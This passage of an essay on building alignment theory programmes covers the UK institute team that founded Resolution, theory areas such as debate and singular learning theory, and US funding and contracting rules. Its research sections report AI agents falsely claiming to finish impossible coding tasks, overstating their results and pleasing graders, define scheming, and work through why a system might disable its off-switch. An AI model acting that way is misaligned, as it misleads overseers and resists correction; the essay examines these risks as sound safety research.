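Irving's other remarks fit this explanation, though people are often polite about former employers, especially ones they still advise. He told 80,000 Hours that the institute had been less bureaucratic than Google DeepMind when he arrived, and only a little more so as it grew. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that friction with the rest of government had decreased in many ways because the team's good results had earned it more freedom. He also thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, which he would be unlikely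 to recommend if government had driven him out.

Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other members of the alignment team went with Geoffrey Irving, and family reasons can't explain why they left. They joined researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies an area of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment, to found Sequent. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution because a friend's company was already using the first name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

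The founding post argues for a new organisation without arguing against a government programme. Resolution gives three main reasons for being large. Its founders expect work in one area of alignment theory to help solve problems in others. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, separate organisations that compare notes every six months would have few chances to help one another in this way. The founders also plan to automate much of the research, which requires engineers and a lot of computing power. Finally, teams within one organisation can share the cost of security, and a large donor can fund one organisation more easily than several.

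The alignment team had relied mostly on what Irving called "field building", which meant paying researchers elsewhere. He now wanted a large staff of his own and heavy investment in automation. The British government could perhaps have paid for this, but there is no sign that anyone asked it to. The most likely explanation is that Irving had to move anyway and his colleagues saw a bigger opportunity in going with him.

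Even a fairly happy team may leave together if a donor offers it far more money and the freedom to choose its own problems, and a small government group can lose most of its experience this way in a few weeks. For the group's founder, this is more worrying than bureaucracy, which better rules might fix.

### What is left in government

The AI Security Institute still works on alignment and related problems, though it is not clear who now leads the alignment team or how many of its researchers stayed. The institute had other teams before the departures, including one that tests models for misalignment. Early in 2026 it was recruiting for another that would study how AI systems acting on their own could cause harm. The advertisement emphasised measures that the British government is well placed to carry out, and expertise found only in government, such as that of the intelligence agencies.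 Teams like these are easier to justify to a minister than theorists, whose results anyone can use.

The fund has fared worse. The February announcement had promised a second round of grants, and the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect it in the summer of 2026. By August the institute had changed its website to say it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no public reason, but the departures may have left too few people to run another round, or the money may have run out. Funding set as a fixed share of a larger budget, like Bell Labs' licence fee, would have been harder to interrupt.

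The institute's management has also changed repeatedly. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* saw the appointment as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), Beaumont then returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped set up the institute, became director in August 2026. A month later the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced another senior appointment. Any informal understandings the alignment team had with the previous leaders may not have lasted, though these changes don't show that the new leaders value theory less.

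### Resolution

Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years of its launch. Most will be based in Berkeley, California, and others will work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. The founders want to keep what they think makes small teams work, including strong-minded leaders, distinct cultures and little time spent on coordination. They have therefore chosen what they call a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors will each run one area of research, with substantial autonomy over its direction, culture and hiring. All of the directors will report to Irving.

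Resolution's research areas resemble the Los Alamos divisions in size, but their directors will have more freedom. Bethe's group leaders worked on parts of one already defined problem, while Resolution's directors will each have their own idea of what the problem is. The initial areas include learning theory and the use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems, but the list will depend partly on who joins. The areas can differ in size, and Irving thinks a few people can be enough.

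The founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them access to its models and solved several practical problems. One of their two reasons for staying independent was that their research might show alignment to be very hard, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". Irving later told 80,000 Hours that the post had put this badly, because it suggested a single alarm at the end. He wants Resolution to publish obstacles all the time and celebrate them as much as successes. He points out that some of the best-known results in theoretical computer science are proofs that a popular method cannot solve a problem.

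The second reason was that the founders thought safety researchers at AI companies had ended up pursuing too few ideas, nearly all of them experimental. Someone might join a company after being promised they could work on something different, and still get drawn into urgent safety work on current models. Vannevar Bush saw the same danger for basic research. The founders admit that it could happen at Resolution too, and hope to prevent it by supporting several approaches from the start.

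Both reasons are about companies but also apply to governments to some extent. A minister may not want to hear that alignment is very hard just after announcing a national programme to solve it, and Irving's experience shows that giving urgent advice can take up a researcher's time even in a friendly institute. But a government does not sell AI models, so it has less reason than a company to hide a discouraging result. It can also act on such a result by regulating the companies.

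Irving also intends to protect people whose ideas fall out of favour. He would keep funding other approaches even if one started to look much better than the rest, because extra money for the leading approach would probably bring diminishing returns, and he expects researchers to disagree until the very end about how much time is left. He wants staff to know that managers will not suddenly take away their resources. He would also avoid letting senior managers silently read junior researchers' online discussions, because people who feel watched move their conversations to private messages.

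Resolution's founders had at first hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, from July 2026, reports a guaranteed $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the group needs. Coefficient Giving, an American funder of research and charities, took six weeks from first conversation to final decision. The British fund had planned to take more than three months to decide on grants of at most £1 million, though it also had hundreds of applications to compare.

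The grant pays for the organisation as a whole, so it is much closer to block funding than anything in the Genesis Mission. The arrangement has two weaknesses. Coefficient Giving is the only funder so far, which leaves Resolution in the position RAND was in with the Air Force, although the founders hope to attract others once they have results. The payment also depends partly on successful hiring, which gives managers a reason to expand the organisation faster.

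Resolution had nearly 30 staff by about August 2026 and was looking for a chief operating officer to work alongside Irving, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. A good part of those staff must have come from its earlier merger with Timaeus. The lower end of Resolution's target looks manageable by Vyssotsky's rule of thumb, but reaching 80 would mean growing much faster than he thought wise. The founders don't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, which saves senior researchers' time. But they worry that this will leave fewer openings for beginners, and that hiring so many experienced people will make it harder for others to start new groups.

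So far Resolution has raised money and recruited people, and it is much too early to judge its research. It has also given up the access to restricted models that a government group could have. Its founders expect that some of the most advanced models will go long periods without being widely available, and that a company may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security. In some cases somebody else, presumably a government, may also have a say in who gets access.

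## The theoretical work alignment needs and how much of it AI can do

Resolution has the money to hire dozens of researchers, but alignment theory is still a small part of its field. In its third annual review of technical AI safety, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its outputs. The figure is rough, because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each area. They also list the approach's assumptions, including that models learn concepts much like ours and find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Many alignment theorists are trying to find out whether such assumptions are true, or how to manage without them.

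### What the theorists are trying to find out

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on work that people can't check directly. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Suppose one system gives a total for an account with a million entries, and the other says the total is wrong. The first must give a subtotal for each half, and the second must say which subtotal is wrong. They divide that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds the judge has only one entry to check. If both systems argue as well as possible, the one that is right about the total wins.

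Theorists can prove results like this about a debate's Nash equilibria. Whether ordinary training would ever reach a safe equilibrium is a separate, open question. Resolution's founders think debate is useless if training would not reach one.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with which solution a system learns when several fit the data. A neural network has a huge number of adjustable settings, and many combinations of them produce the same behaviour. The theory assigns each solution a number λ, which is lower when more of the nearby combinations behave almost identically. For an idealised statistical learner with n training examples, the solution that wins is roughly the one with the lowest value of

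nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average error per example and the logarithm is natural. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and an intricate one has L = 0.05 and λ = 50. With 1,000 examples the crude solution scores 169 and the intricate one 395, so the crude one wins. With 20,000 examples the scores are 2,099 and 1,495, and the intricate one wins. The learner can therefore switch quite suddenly from one kind of behaviour to another as the data grows.

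The worrying case for alignment is one where two models have the same L. A model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever their checks reward might make equally few errors in training. The formula predicts that training will then favour the model with the lower λ, but nobody knows which model that is or how closely the training of real networks follows the formula.

Researchers working on heuristic arguments try to estimate the chance of failures too rare to find by testing. It takes about three million tests without a failure to be fairly sure that the chance is below one in a million. At that rate, a model would still fail 10,000 times a day if a billion people each asked it ten questions a day.

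The main group working on this is the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, an account of a two-week visit by someone trained in statistical physics, explains its approach. ARC's guiding idea is that reasoning from a model's inner workings should do at least as well as testing it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once. If theorists can show from the model's workings that each condition has a chance below 10⁻¹⁰, and that the three are independent, the chance of catastrophe is below 10⁻³⁰. No feasible number of tests could establish that. But if a single cause can bring about all three conditions, the theorists can guarantee only that the chance is below 10⁻¹⁰. The visitor found that the daily work was mostly arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. His host, the physicist Mike Winer, works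 with ARC while holding a post at the Institute for Advanced Study.

Agent foundations is the study of what a rational decision-maker would do, regardless of how it was built. One question in the field is how to design a system that lets people switch it off. Suppose a system scores 10 points for finishing its task. If it gets 0 when someone switches it off, it has a reason to disable the switch. If it gets 12, it has a reason to provoke people into using the switch. If it gets exactly 10, it is indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new system it builds. Theorists have proposed other rules, but none is generally accepted.

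Resolution's founders expect partial answers from one area to fill gaps in another. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, and scalable oversight might show which behaviour to aim for.

### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

Some theorists who work on debate want to prove an asymptotic guarantee. This is a theorem that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if certain quantities, such as the amount of data or training time, are large enough.

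"Large enough" may mean very large. Suppose a theorem shows that the chance of failure after n training examples is at most C/√n, for some fixed number C. If C is 1, a trillion examples guarantee a chance of at most one in a million, but if C is 1,000, the same guarantee takes a million times as many. A proof that leaves C unknown can't be used to work out how many examples are enough. Shannon's theorem about noisy channels had a similar weakness, since it proved that good codes existed but engineers still had to find them.

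The theorem also depends on assumptions, which for debate include that training gets both systems close to their best play and that the judge is right about the small questions at the end. Theorists have proved asymptotic guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms, but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders don't expect to prove one. They want to prove theorems about an idealised kind of training and then make real training as close to it as possible, which they hope would give developers some confidence even where the assumptions are not strictly true.

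The Los Alamos theorists also relied on an assumption about neutron scattering that they knew was false, but they had test cases from which they could tell how little error it caused.

### How far this is from bomb theory in 1943

When Bethe's division started work, its members already had the exact equation for how neutrons spread and an agreed definition of critical mass, and they could use better measurements to correct a poor prediction.

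Alignment theorists still disagree about what they should be measuring. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) defines a scheming AI system as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and notes that other common definitions cover only systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that secretly steered its users towards one company's products would fit the paper's definition but not the narrower ones. Two careful teams could therefore study the same model and disagree about whether it was scheming.

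Nobody can safely run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a very capable system real power and see what it does. Researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or small models trained to misbehave, and then have to judge how far the results carry over. Bowkis and colleagues contrast this with nineteenth-century physics. Physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. Being wrong for decades did them little harm, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake.

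The bomb theorists did face one such question, whether a nuclear explosion could start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They could not find out by trying, so they relied on calculation, and they knew enough about the reactions to show that the air would lose energy faster than it could gain it. Alignment theorists would need similar confidence but have no agreed equation to calculate from.

Resolution's founders reply that theorists can already alternate theory and experiment on today's models. They would build a theory to explain some experiments, then test its predictions in new ones. The formula from singular learning theory, for instance, predicts sudden changes during training, which researchers can look for in small networks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar test for oversight methods, in which non-experts would supervise AI work that only an expert can properly check, and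 the expert's verdict would show whether the method had worked.

These experiments are worth doing because they can expose bad theories, but it is less clear whether they can confirm a good one. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers can test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than people, partly because current models often write down their intentions as they reason or misbehave in obvious ways. A theory could pass every test on such models and still be wrong about a system that is better at hiding what it is doing.

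### The proofs of 2026

Since so few people do this work, it matters a great deal whether AI can do it. AI systems made major progress in mathematics in 2026, which De Toffoli and Duede describe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September, OpenAI released a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow that had drawn von Neumann into military work. Hundreds of other solutions followed in October.

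On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI system Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that the Lean community certified it within a day, although nobody has read it through. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages. He called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

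A few hours after the announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript containing Alessandro Masullo's own proof of the hypothesis. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years without AI. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), reports that the original plan was to spend another year improving the manuscript and showing it to experts before making it public. Claude's proof, though much longer, did not need that wait because it was checked automatically.

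AI is also good at the sort of calculation that Bethe's theorists spent their days on. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results from a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, for an average of less than $3 each. An alignment programme could probably give AI much of the service work that competed for theorists' time at Los Alamos.

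Some mathematicians and philosophers are unhappy about proofs that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, so the Riemann result falls short. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who says "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Terence Tao, who urges his colleagues to focus less on being first to a proof and more on digesting it.

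For alignment, understanding the proof probably matters less than understanding the theorem. Mathematicians have agreed since the 19th century on what the Riemann hypothesis means, so they can trust a computer to check the steps of a proof. An alignment theorem would need a definition of something like "honest" or "unsafe", and a proof checker such as Lean cannot check whether that definition matches what people care about. A flawless proof that used the wrong definition could do harm because it would look convincing. Readable proofs would still help people see which assumptions the proof depends on and whether a particular AI system meets them.

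### Whether AI can tell which ideas are worth pursuing

Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They think current models are clearly worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. The limited evidence mostly supports them, but very little of it concerns theory.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognise a promising research proposal. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only about 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only the scores in which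 they had strong confidence.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preferred choice in 77% of these pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed in 60%.

With so few pairs, each model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so even 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Fable scored higher, at 69%, on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* thought neither side had really had a chance to think, since the researchers seemed to have spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model apparently could not search the web. And the test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which projects would succeed.

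Being good at other work doesn't seem to help a model much on this test. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Small differences in score mean little in a test of this size, but a model with much better judgement should have stood out.

The research group Epoch AI instead tested whether AI agents could invent a new training method as good as one from a recent paper that the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Most human projects would probably fail this test too, because Epoch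 compared the agents with a published success.

AI does much better when someone has already defined the problem and found a way to measure progress. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that worked on ten known faults in small models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 people, each of whom had at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant fault. The study doesn't show that the improvements would survive a lot of further training, and researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas given more time and resources. Still, it is good evidence that AI can already do useful alignment research on problems people have made measurable.

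This difference may put alignment theorists under more pressure. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want, train a model, test it and try again, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers often can't. If capabilities speed up and conceptual work on alignment doesn't, theorists will have less time to finish that work.

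People still make the most important decisions. AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November 2026, notes that they still set research priorities at AI companies and judge which ideas and results to pursue. For now, AI helps theorists a great deal with proofs and calculations, but it does not replace them in deciding what to prove.

### Theory as a filter for automated research

Resolution's founders see this as a reason to employ theorists now. Once agents can produce research in large quantities, somebody has to separate real progress from work that only looks like it, and they think theory can help. They consider a proof "worth a thousand experiments", and even an incomplete one worth hundreds.

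Suppose agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which ten work. An experiment that passes all ten good ideas, but also 10% of the bad ones, leaves 109 ideas, more than nine in ten of them bad. Adding a theoretical check with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of the experiment's, leaves only about 20 ideas, half of them good. A small group of theorists could then examine each one. But if the experiment and the theory share a mistaken assumption, the second check may remove very few of the bad ideas.

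Bowkis and colleagues worry most about shared mistakes of this kind. In their paper, they set aside the possibility that AI agents deliberately sabotage research, and argue that honest agents could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, later helped found Resolution, so its founders know these objections well.

Part of the problem is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. When reviewers can't tell good work from bad, this training tends to leave in the mistakes they miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks he already sees something similar in GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at pleasing an AI grader and poor at working out what its user wanted. That is one commentator's impression, but Bowkis and colleagues also cite tests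 from earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks 29% of the time.

AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. More capable agents might eventually rely on arguments that no human can follow. Machine-checked proofs would help reviewers verify the steps of such arguments, but not judge whether a theorem is relevant.

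Combining the evidence is harder still. Suppose developers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. They then see ten reassuring studies. Each had a 50% chance of being reassuring if the model was scheming, and was certain to be reassuring if it was not. If the studies are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whatever the model was like, the chance of scheming is about 9%, even though nobody made a mistake in any single study. Agents that share training are likely to share assumptions. Debate does not solve this, because it was designed for arguments whose parts fit together by simple logic.

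Bowkis and colleagues show how automated research could go wrong, but not how often it would. Human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors. To address this, Resolution is looking for several kinds of check that are unlikely to make the same mistakes, including people with good judgement, experiments, proofs and AI models from different companies. Its founders admit that this may not work in time.

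Researchers can at least measure how good AI judgement is becoming. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI agents the notes, code and intermediate documents from a finished project they have not seen, having them continue the work, and comparing what they do with what the human researchers did. A theory group inside a government programme could collect such records from its first day, including records from failed projects.

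## Setting up the group step by step: which arrangements transfer

An old arrangement will work in an alignment programme only if the conditions it depended on still hold. A founder can check them one decision at a time, from what the group works on to what happens to people who disagree. For an American programme, several of the answers depend on current federal rules about pay, budgets and research contracts.

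### Questions, size and rank

Bethe's theorists at Los Alamos worked on the questions that the laboratory could not settle by experiment, and they could divide the work because they had an agreed equation. Only part of this arrangement transfers to an alignment programme. The programme will also have questions that it can't test directly, and its theorists should take those. But they will have no agreed equation, so their leader can't divide the work among them in the first week.

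One way to sort questions is by whether two competent teams could run the same experiment and still disagree about what it showed. Teams could disagree in this way about whether a model is scheming, so that question belongs with theorists. Experimenters and AI agents can take a question like whether a small model flatters its users less than it did last month, because the teams would probably agree on the result.

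Bacher and Rabi advised having five to ten people in a group and five to ten groups in a division. This advice transfers because it depended on how many people a leader can keep up with, which has not changed since 1943. The Los Alamos total of about a hundred people doesn't transfer, because many of them did arithmetic. Thirty to forty theorists are probably enough, with each group following its own idea of the problem.

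*Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggests starting smaller still. A few theorists, experimenters and officials would work on one narrow problem, such as a single assumption in a safety case, and such teams could join up later. The main risk it describes is that a government will fix a goal too early, although it also says that the British AI Security Institute had clear goals and still left room for pure research. A founder could run one or two of these teams while waiting for the programme's main funding.

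Giving the theory group equal rank with the other divisions also transfers in part. Bethe's seat on the governing board mattered because the laboratory had one goal and needed theory to reach it. An alignment programme can build and test models whenever it has the computing power, so its managers may think they can do without theory. The programme may also have more than one goal. IFP, a think tank, points out that the Genesis Mission has 26 challenges, whereas the Manhattan Project had one.

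Rank is more useful to the theorists' leader if it comes with a role in a particular decision. For example, before any large training run, the leader could write a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the safety claim, and the programme's head would have to answer it in writing. A deputy can attend administrative meetings.

### Money

Bell funded its researchers with a percentage of telephone revenue, which did not depend on their latest results. The closest equivalent in the US government today is laboratory-directed research. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. Each laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of nearly all its work and spends the money on projects its staff propose. The Atomic Energy Commission, the department's predecessor, allowed this from the beginning, partly to help the laboratories keep their best people.

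The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026) puts total spending on laboratory-directed research at $1.01 billion across 2,648 projects, or 4.25% of the laboratories' cost base. The share ranged from 0.74% at Fermilab to 5.92% at Lawrence Livermore, just under the 6% ceiling in the U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development*. Until recently the department reviewed every project before it began. Its site offices now approve each laboratory's programme as a whole and don't have to approve individual projects, under an August order, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026).

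This money allows a good deal of freedom, but only for small projects. They normally last no more than 36 months, and the average one cost about $380,000 in 2025. Shannon and Bellman both needed more than three years. A laboratory also can't use this money for a project that needs other funds to reach its technical goals, so it would make an awkward main income for a theory division. The money can also be redirected to current priorities. IFP reports that some of the Genesis Mission's early funding came from it. Bell's arrangement therefore transfers in part. A founder can copy the percentage, but should ask for it as block funding for the whole division.

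The federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) grew directly out of RAND's broad contract. A contractor runs each centre for a government agency over the long term. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) lists 41 centres, sponsored by 12 agencies. RAND's original Air Force project is still one of them, and spent $47.8 million of federal research money in 2024. A centre can also be small; one that advises the White House on science policy spent $12 million.

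The broad contract transfers, because the law still allows it and an alignment programme would have a lasting need for advice. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the government's purchasing rules, encourages long-term relationships and limits each agreement to five years, with renewals of up to five more. One national laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. To set up a new centre, an agency has to do the following:

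- Check that no existing organisation can do the work as effectively.
- Publish a notice at least 90 days before it issues the contract.
- Have experts of its own who can judge the centre's work.
- Notify the White House science office and get the approval of the agency's head.

Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new federally funded research and development centres, so the Air Force could not sponsor a new centre for alignment as it did RAND in 1948. The founder would need another sponsor, such as the Department of Energy, or a place inside an existing centre.

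A five-year agreement does not guarantee five years of money, because Congress decides most research budgets every year and is often late. The 2026 budget year began on 1 October 2025, but HFES's *FY 2026 Appropriations and Federal Policy Outlook*, a research society's newsletter, dates the package containing the full defence budget to 22 January 2026. According to LegiList, a website that summarises legislation, the stopgap law for that year generally barred agencies from using its money to start anything they had not funded the year before. A new group waiting for money in the defence package would have lost nearly four months, and perhaps some of its recruits.

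Reserves are the best remedy, but RAND waited too long to ask for them. The Federal Acquisition Regulation now requires a centre's agreement to specify how the centre will identify and use its reserves, so the founder can ask for them at the first negotiation, when the sponsor is most eager.

The legal form alone will not protect conceptual work. Gallo finds that basic research fell from 38% of federally funded work at these centres in 2007 to 21% in 2024, while applied research rose from 25% to 40%. This doesn't prove that anyone cut basic research, because total spending grew a great deal over the longer period since 2001. But most of the new work went outside basic research, which is a reason to write the theorists' share into the agreement.

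### Problem choice and service work

RAND could turn down Air Force requests because the Air Force needed its work and had few alternatives. An alignment programme may also have few alternatives at first, because so few people work on alignment theory. But an FFRDC's work must fit the mission in its agreement, and at the Defense Department the main sponsor must approve all work in advance. An alignment programme could therefore copy part of RAND's freedom. The sponsor should set the subject, and the theorists' leader should choose the problems within it.

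The sponsor's wording of the mission strongly affects what the theorists can work on. RAND's mission was very loose, but today's rules require one clear enough to distinguish the centre's work from what other contractors could do. "The conditions under which AI systems reliably pursue what their users intend" would probably meet that requirement and leave room for most of alignment theory. A list of this year's safety tests would also meet it, but the theorists would have to renegotiate the list whenever they had a new idea.

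Los Alamos put no limit on how much help its theorists gave to experimenters. That was tolerable in a two-year wartime project, but an alignment programme may last much longer and has more fundamental questions left to answer. The help is worth copying, with a limit on how much theorists are obliged to give.

A cap on service work is the obvious replacement. Congress already limits the staff-years that the Defense Department can use at its centres. According to Gallo, defence officials complained that demand far exceeded the limit and that they had to postpone work to later years. For a theory group, this scarcity is partly the purpose, because it makes people decide which requests matter. Some useful requests will have to wait, so the programme needs an exception for real emergencies.

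### Hiring and pay

Mervin Kelly wanted researchers as good as those at the best universities, and he wanted only people expert in research to choose them and set their pay. Getting such researchers depended on Bell Labs being able to compete with other employers, and an ordinary government office could not now compete with the AI companies that want the same people. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), a memorandum from the head of the federal personnel office, gives the usual pay limits. Special laws in the U.S. Code set higher limits for particular agencies: *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science* for DARPA, another section for defence laboratories, and *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* for the Department of Energy.

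| Kind of post | Highest basic pay, 2026 | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary civil service scale | $197,200 | – |
| Senior scientific post | $228,000 | – |
| Energy Department special post | $228,000, plus up to $25,000 a year | 60 posts |
| Defence laboratory special post | $379,650, or more if the head of the military department approves | Five posts per military department; under five years |
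| DARPA special post | $438,450 | 140 posts; four years, with up to two more |

The DARPA figure is one and a half times the Vice President's official salary. DARPA's terms are long enough for a project like Bellman's but would not have kept Lloyd Shapley at RAND for a quarter of a century. High pay may also deter a theorist who expects to return to an AI company, because, as Kupor notes, federal employees with basic pay of $197,220 or more face certain legal restrictions after they leave.

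Kelly's standard can transfer to a contractor but not to an ordinary federal office. Gallo writes that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring don't apply to FFRDCs, because contractors operate them. This exemption is probably the strongest practical argument for employing theorists outside the civil service. A contractor can also let theorists choose their colleagues, as JASON's members do.

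An alignment programme could also easily copy the use of retained consultants, but only for the jobs they did well in earlier programmes, such as finding mistakes in a defined proposal, because each consultant can spare only a few weeks a year.

RAND required everyone to have a security clearance, but a government alignment programme should require one only for theorists who must see secret material. American clearances normally go only to citizens, and today's equivalents of the émigrés who led much of Bethe's division may not be citizens yet.

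### Information, experiments and computing

Scientists at Los Alamos could talk freely inside the laboratory because the army had put two fences around nearly everyone who knew the secrets. An alignment programme could copy this openness only in part. It could let its staff discuss its own results freely, but many of the facts its theorists need would belong to competing companies, which would not want a rival's former employee to read about their unreleased models.

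An FFRDC has some advantage here because its agreement gives it access to sensitive and company-owned information that an ordinary contractor would not get. In return, it must stay free of conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs to its sponsor and not use what it learns to compete with private companies. Theorists who own shares in an AI company, or plan to join one, would make these conditions harder to meet. IFP suggests that the Genesis Mission build systems that show different users different parts of the same data or models. This would help protect company secrets, as long as the people who set the permissions don't also restrict the programme's own discussions.

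An alignment programme can copy Bethe's practice of assigning theorists to particular experimental groups, and it may work better now. The practice depended on nearby experiments producing results soon enough to change the theory, and a team can train and test a small model far more quickly than Los Alamos could obtain plutonium. Theorists should also be able to request experiments. If the programme reserves a little of its experimenters' time for these requests, theorists will not have to trade favours to test an idea.

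Los Alamos put its computing groups inside the Theoretical Division, and an alignment theory group could likewise have its own computing staff. AI can now do much of what the human computers did, but somebody has to run the AI agents, check proofs by machine and notice when an answer is nonsense. Owning the machines does not transfer, because everyone in an alignment programme will want the same expensive chips, but a guaranteed number of computing hours each year would do as well. The group could also copy Kelly's rule that professional managers should look after budgets and workshops, since any large organisation can hire them.

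### Review and disagreement

Bell's managers ranked researchers every year, and the ranking worked, to the extent it did, because most of the managers had done research themselves. This practice transfers in part. A theory group can use yearly judgements to set pay and notice people who are stuck, but it shouldn't use them to decide whether a line of conceptual work has failed.

The sponsor's reviews are harder to arrange. Before renewing an FFRDC's agreement, an agency must examine whether it still needs the centre, what the alternatives are and how well the centre has performed. The agency must also have people who can judge the work, and in alignment theory many of those people would be in the group or competing with it. Reviewers from neighbouring fields, such as theoretical computer science and statistics, could at least judge whether the proofs are sound and the questions clear.

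An agency can also put the contract up for competition. Gallo cites a 2009 Department of Energy estimate that this takes about 18 months of staff time and costs each bidder $3 million to $5 million. The department used competition partly to fix problems at its laboratories, including lost hard drives and injuries, but admitted that in most cases the new contractors had not performed better overall than the old ones. A theory group's main asset is its people, who could leave during those 18 months, so competition should be a last resort.

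None of the four institutions offers a good model for handling dissent. Michael Noll says Bell Labs told him to leave after he did an inconvenient calculation. The safest dissenters were people like von Neumann, who had a permanent post somewhere else. A new group can copy that arrangement only for theorists whose universities will keep a job open for them, so its founder should negotiate such leave wherever possible.

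Others need a formal route. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes stronger legal protection for whistleblowers as well as an anonymous representative. One existing law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger". She suggests extending it to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. This matters particularly to theorists, who will often object that nobody knows whether a system is safe, which is hard to call a specific danger. Until the law changes, the group's agreement could give theorists the right to publish unclassified negative results after a fixed delay, say 60 days, whatever the programme's managers think of them.

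### Four designs compared

A founder can combine these arrangements in four main ways.

| Design | Guards against | Invites |
|---|---|---|
| Division inside the programme | Theory that ignores what the host knows and needs | Too much service work; pressure to agree with managers |
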